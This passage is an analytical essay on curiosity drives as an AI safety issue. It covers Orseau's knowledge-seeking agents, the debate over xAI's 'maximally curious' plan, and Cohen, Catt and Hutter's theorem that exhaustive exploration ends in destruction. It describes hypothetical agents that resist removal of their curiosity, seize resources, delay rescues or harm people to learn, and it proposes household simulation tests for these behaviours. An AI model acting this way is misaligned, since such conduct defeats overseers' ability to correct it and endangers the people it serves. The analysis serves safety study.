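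When checking what a curious agent would do, the most important question is whether its environment is deterministic. Laurent Orseau's 2011 agent chooses actions that make its observations as varied as possible, which works only if nothing happens by chance. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), he acknowledged that the agent could treat noise as information and stare at a detuned television forever, and he allowed that one could call this self-delusion. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls this kind of agent entropy-seeking and contrasts it with an information-seeking agent, which maximizes expected information gain.

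*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proved that the information-seeking version doesn't mistake noise for information. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, presumably because a trapped agent has little left to learn. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the difference with a small grid in which one tile next to the agent's starting point produces random observations. Two entropy-seeking agents stop exploring and watch the tile, while the information-seeking agent ignores it and explores the grid. The test is easy to copy because it needs only a noise source near the agent's starting point.

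None of this answers Yudkowsky's objection, because a delusion box shows the agent what it asked for, while the encryption device reveals a key it didn't know. An information seeker with unlimited computing power would lose interest once it understood how the device worked, because it would learn nothing new about the world's laws from another random key. But a real agent with limited computing power and a reward for compression could find the device fascinating. Designers therefore can't rely on the formal results to rule out an agent making puzzles for itself.

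Ring and Orseau praise the knowledge seeker because it behaves as designed and stays interested in the real world, but these properties have little to do with whether it is safe. The real world includes people, so the agent would be interested in them too. In a part of the analysis where the environment can rewrite the agent's code, the knowledge seeker has to prevent such changes to keep learning. If developers later wanted to remove its curiosity, it would have a reason to stop them.

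### Curiosity about people

In the exchange about the burning house, Byrnes was less worried about whether an AI without curiosity could find a way to save someone than about whether it would try. He doesn't want an AI that cares about his welfare but is also so curious about how people behave when they are on fire that it feels torn about rescuing him. He therefore thinks a curiosity drive makes an AI less aligned with what people want, even if it makes the AI more capable.

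The usual formulas for curiosity rewards make this conflict worse in emergencies. Fires, accidents and panics are rare, so they are more novel and surprising than ordinary life, and an agent usually has more to learn from them. The reward is therefore likely to be strongest when people most need the agent to concentrate on something else.

Weighting the curiosity bonus carefully can help. Suppose the bonus is at most 1 per step, its weight β is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The most curiosity reward the agent can expect from now on is 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10. If its value function assigns the rescue a value above 10, curiosity can't make it abandon the rescue. It won't wait and watch either, since each step of delay loses more than 1% of 10, or 0.1, the most that watching can add. But this guarantee requires an upper limit on the bonus, which surprise doesn't have. It also requires a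 value function that assigns the rescue a high enough value, and it doesn't cover harms that the reward function leaves out.

Byrnes makes a related criticism of LeCun's architecture, in which curiosity is one of the suggested hard-wired costs. A curious agent has reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and keep anyone from changing what it wants, because these help it learn more. Removing curiosity might not be possible if the agent needs it to learn at all, and it wouldn't be enough, since a desire to design better solar cells creates similar incentives. LeCun also wants built-in motives for kindness, but Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to specify them.

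### The plan for a maximally curious AI

Elon Musk, by contrast, has proposed curiosity as a source of safety. When he launched his company xAI in 2023, he said he wanted a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe. He expected it to favor humanity because people make the universe more interesting, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred instilling curiosity to programming morality into an AI, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI taught to be good could easily become the opposite.

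In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander is fond of xAI's plan to build a curious AI but argues that it would be bad if it worked. He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually learn what there was to know and move on. It might also decide that dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest was more efficient.

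These examples are deliberately extravagant, but the main point is sound. Nothing in any curiosity formula gives an agent a reason to treat interesting things well. The argument that the agent would move on is especially strong against information gain and learning progress, because those rewards disappear once the agent has learned a subject. People would be safe only while they remained interesting and the best way to study them was to leave them alone.

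Alexander also doubts that xAI could build such an AI. Training rewards curious-looking behavior, which many different goals could produce. For example, an AI might explore Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune throughout its training because it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might prefer an empty solar system because it could be certain what was there. This objection is weaker against a hand-written curiosity term like the one Byrnes describes, since the programmers can read the formula, but they still can't be sure what value function the agent will learn from it.

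The plan also raises the question of whose values to use. People are more curious about some things than others. A child may love dinosaurs and be bored by history homework. An AI that shared people's interests would need some ranking of subjects, and someone would have to decide whose ranking to use.

Musk later emphasized "truth-seeking" more than curiosity. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), Yudkowsky and Soares describe how, in 2025, xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", and he planned to train new versions on cleaner data. The incident is good evidence that xAI couldn't reliably give its AI the character it wanted, but very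 weak evidence about curiosity, since an instruction about political claims isn't a reward for learning.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence that really valued truth above everything else would be lethal, because keeping people happy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths. This is essentially Alexander's objection, and both arguments apply to an AI that wants only knowledge, not to one in which curiosity is a small part of what it wants.

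Byrnes argues that human kindness comes from innate drives other than curiosity, such as drives for friendship, compassion and following norms. This is his answer to the most natural defense of Musk's plan, which is that people are curious too and most of them are kind. He points to sociopaths, who have ordinary curiosity, hunger and pain but are kind only when it benefits them. If he is right, an AI with curiosity but without those social drives would be more like a curious sociopath than a curious scientist. His evidence is partly his own acquaintance with sociopaths, and it shows only that curiosity isn't enough for kindness. Curiosity about people might still help someone who is already inclined to be kind, by making them want to understand what others need. But that inclination depends on the other drives, so this possibility doesn't answer his objection to the plan.

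Alexander advises starting with AI that follows orders. Its owner can order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it starts harming people, which isn't an option for an owner who starts with a maximally curious AI.

A designer can look for these problems in a simulated household:

1. Stage an emergency the agent has never seen, such as a kitchen fire with someone trapped behind the table. Run it with the curiosity weight at zero, at its normal value and at ten times that value, and compare how long the agent takes to help. Any delay that grows with the weight comes from curiosity.
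2. Let the agent cause small mishaps that would teach it something about people, such as hiding their keys or switching off the lights. Count how often it does so with and without the curiosity term.
3. Tell the agent that its curiosity term will be removed tomorrow, and give it an opportunity to interfere.

A bad result in any of these tests is strong evidence of a problem, but a good result is weaker evidence of safety, because a capable agent may recognize a test and the simulated people may be too simple for the agent to want to experiment on them.

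### An agent that tries everything

A curious agent can also endanger itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that some agents are certain to do so if they explore enough to meet a standard of good performance called asymptotic optimality.

The standard is strong asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if, in every computable environment, the value of what it does eventually approaches the value of the best thing it could do from its current position. This is easier to meet than it sounds because opportunities the agent has already lost don't count against it. For example, an agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit is already doing as well as it can from there.

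The first of the proof's two steps shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has jumped off a cliff 50 times in some simulation and never gained anything. There is a computable environment that has behaved exactly like the simulation so far, but in which the 51st jump leads to maximal reward forever. An agent that never jumps again would do badly there, so it wouldn't meet the standard. The same reasoning applies after 51 jumps, and to any other sequence of actions in any situation that keeps recurring.

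The second step uses this to work out the agent's chance of survival. If some sequence of actions has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 100 tries is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 is at most 0.7%. Over an endless life the chance falls to zero, so the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of self-destruction without losing most of its other abilities too.

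Cohen and colleagues named the theorem after the agent's destruction, but it applies to any event the agent could recognize from its experience, including injury to other people. If the agent repeatedly has an opportunity to injure someone, then with probability 1 it will eventually do so or lose the opportunity.

It depends on several assumptions:

- The agent lives forever and its environment never resets.
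- It can't rule out any computable environment in advance.
- It meets the standard in all of those environments.
- No course of action in its true environment gives nearly maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption. An agent in such a paradise could stop exploring, though they add that all the existing agents of this kind would keep trying everything even there.

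A slightly weaker result holds for agents that approach the best performance only on average over time. The theorem covers several known designs, including Inq, the subject of *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Inq is more likely to start an exploratory expedition the more it expects to learn from it, even if that means less reward.

An ordinary curiosity drive doesn't make an agent like this. Most agents trained so far would fail the standard because they would eventually stop trying things that never gave a reward. AIXI also fails it. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another may start giving 1 forever at some unknown time. At first, trying the uncertain action once has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failure at step 100, the agent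 assigns a probability of 1 in 103 to the action ever giving a reward. Trying it again then has a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up.

One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't jump, though it bothered him that he would never find out. The theorem supports his decision, since an agent that is certain to find every opportunity will also find every disaster. But the disaster could take far longer to arrive than any machine will run, so the theorem is better as an argument against demanding perfect exploration than as a prediction about a particular robot.

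Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores by handing control to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more information Mentee expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that it hands over control less and less often. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, it did better than both its weak mentor and existing agents that try everything. The proof assumes that Mentee's initial hypotheses include the mentor's true way of acting, and the method's safety depends on the mentor avoiding dangerous actions. Although expected information gain determines when Mentee explores, Mentee isn't rewarded for information, so it fails the three-part test for a curiosity drive.

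A designer can test for reckless exploration by including an irreversible action in a simulation, such as a jump down a stairwell, and recording how often the agent tries it as training continues. A falling rate doesn't guarantee that the jumps will stop. If the chance of a jump on day t is 1/t, the agent will have jumped about 7 times on average by day 1,000 and about 14 times by day 1,000,000, and the expected total will keep growing without limit. If the chance is 1/t², the expected total never exceeds 1.65. That is still too many for a robot that can't survive one fall, so the designer should block the stairs or have the robot ask someone first.
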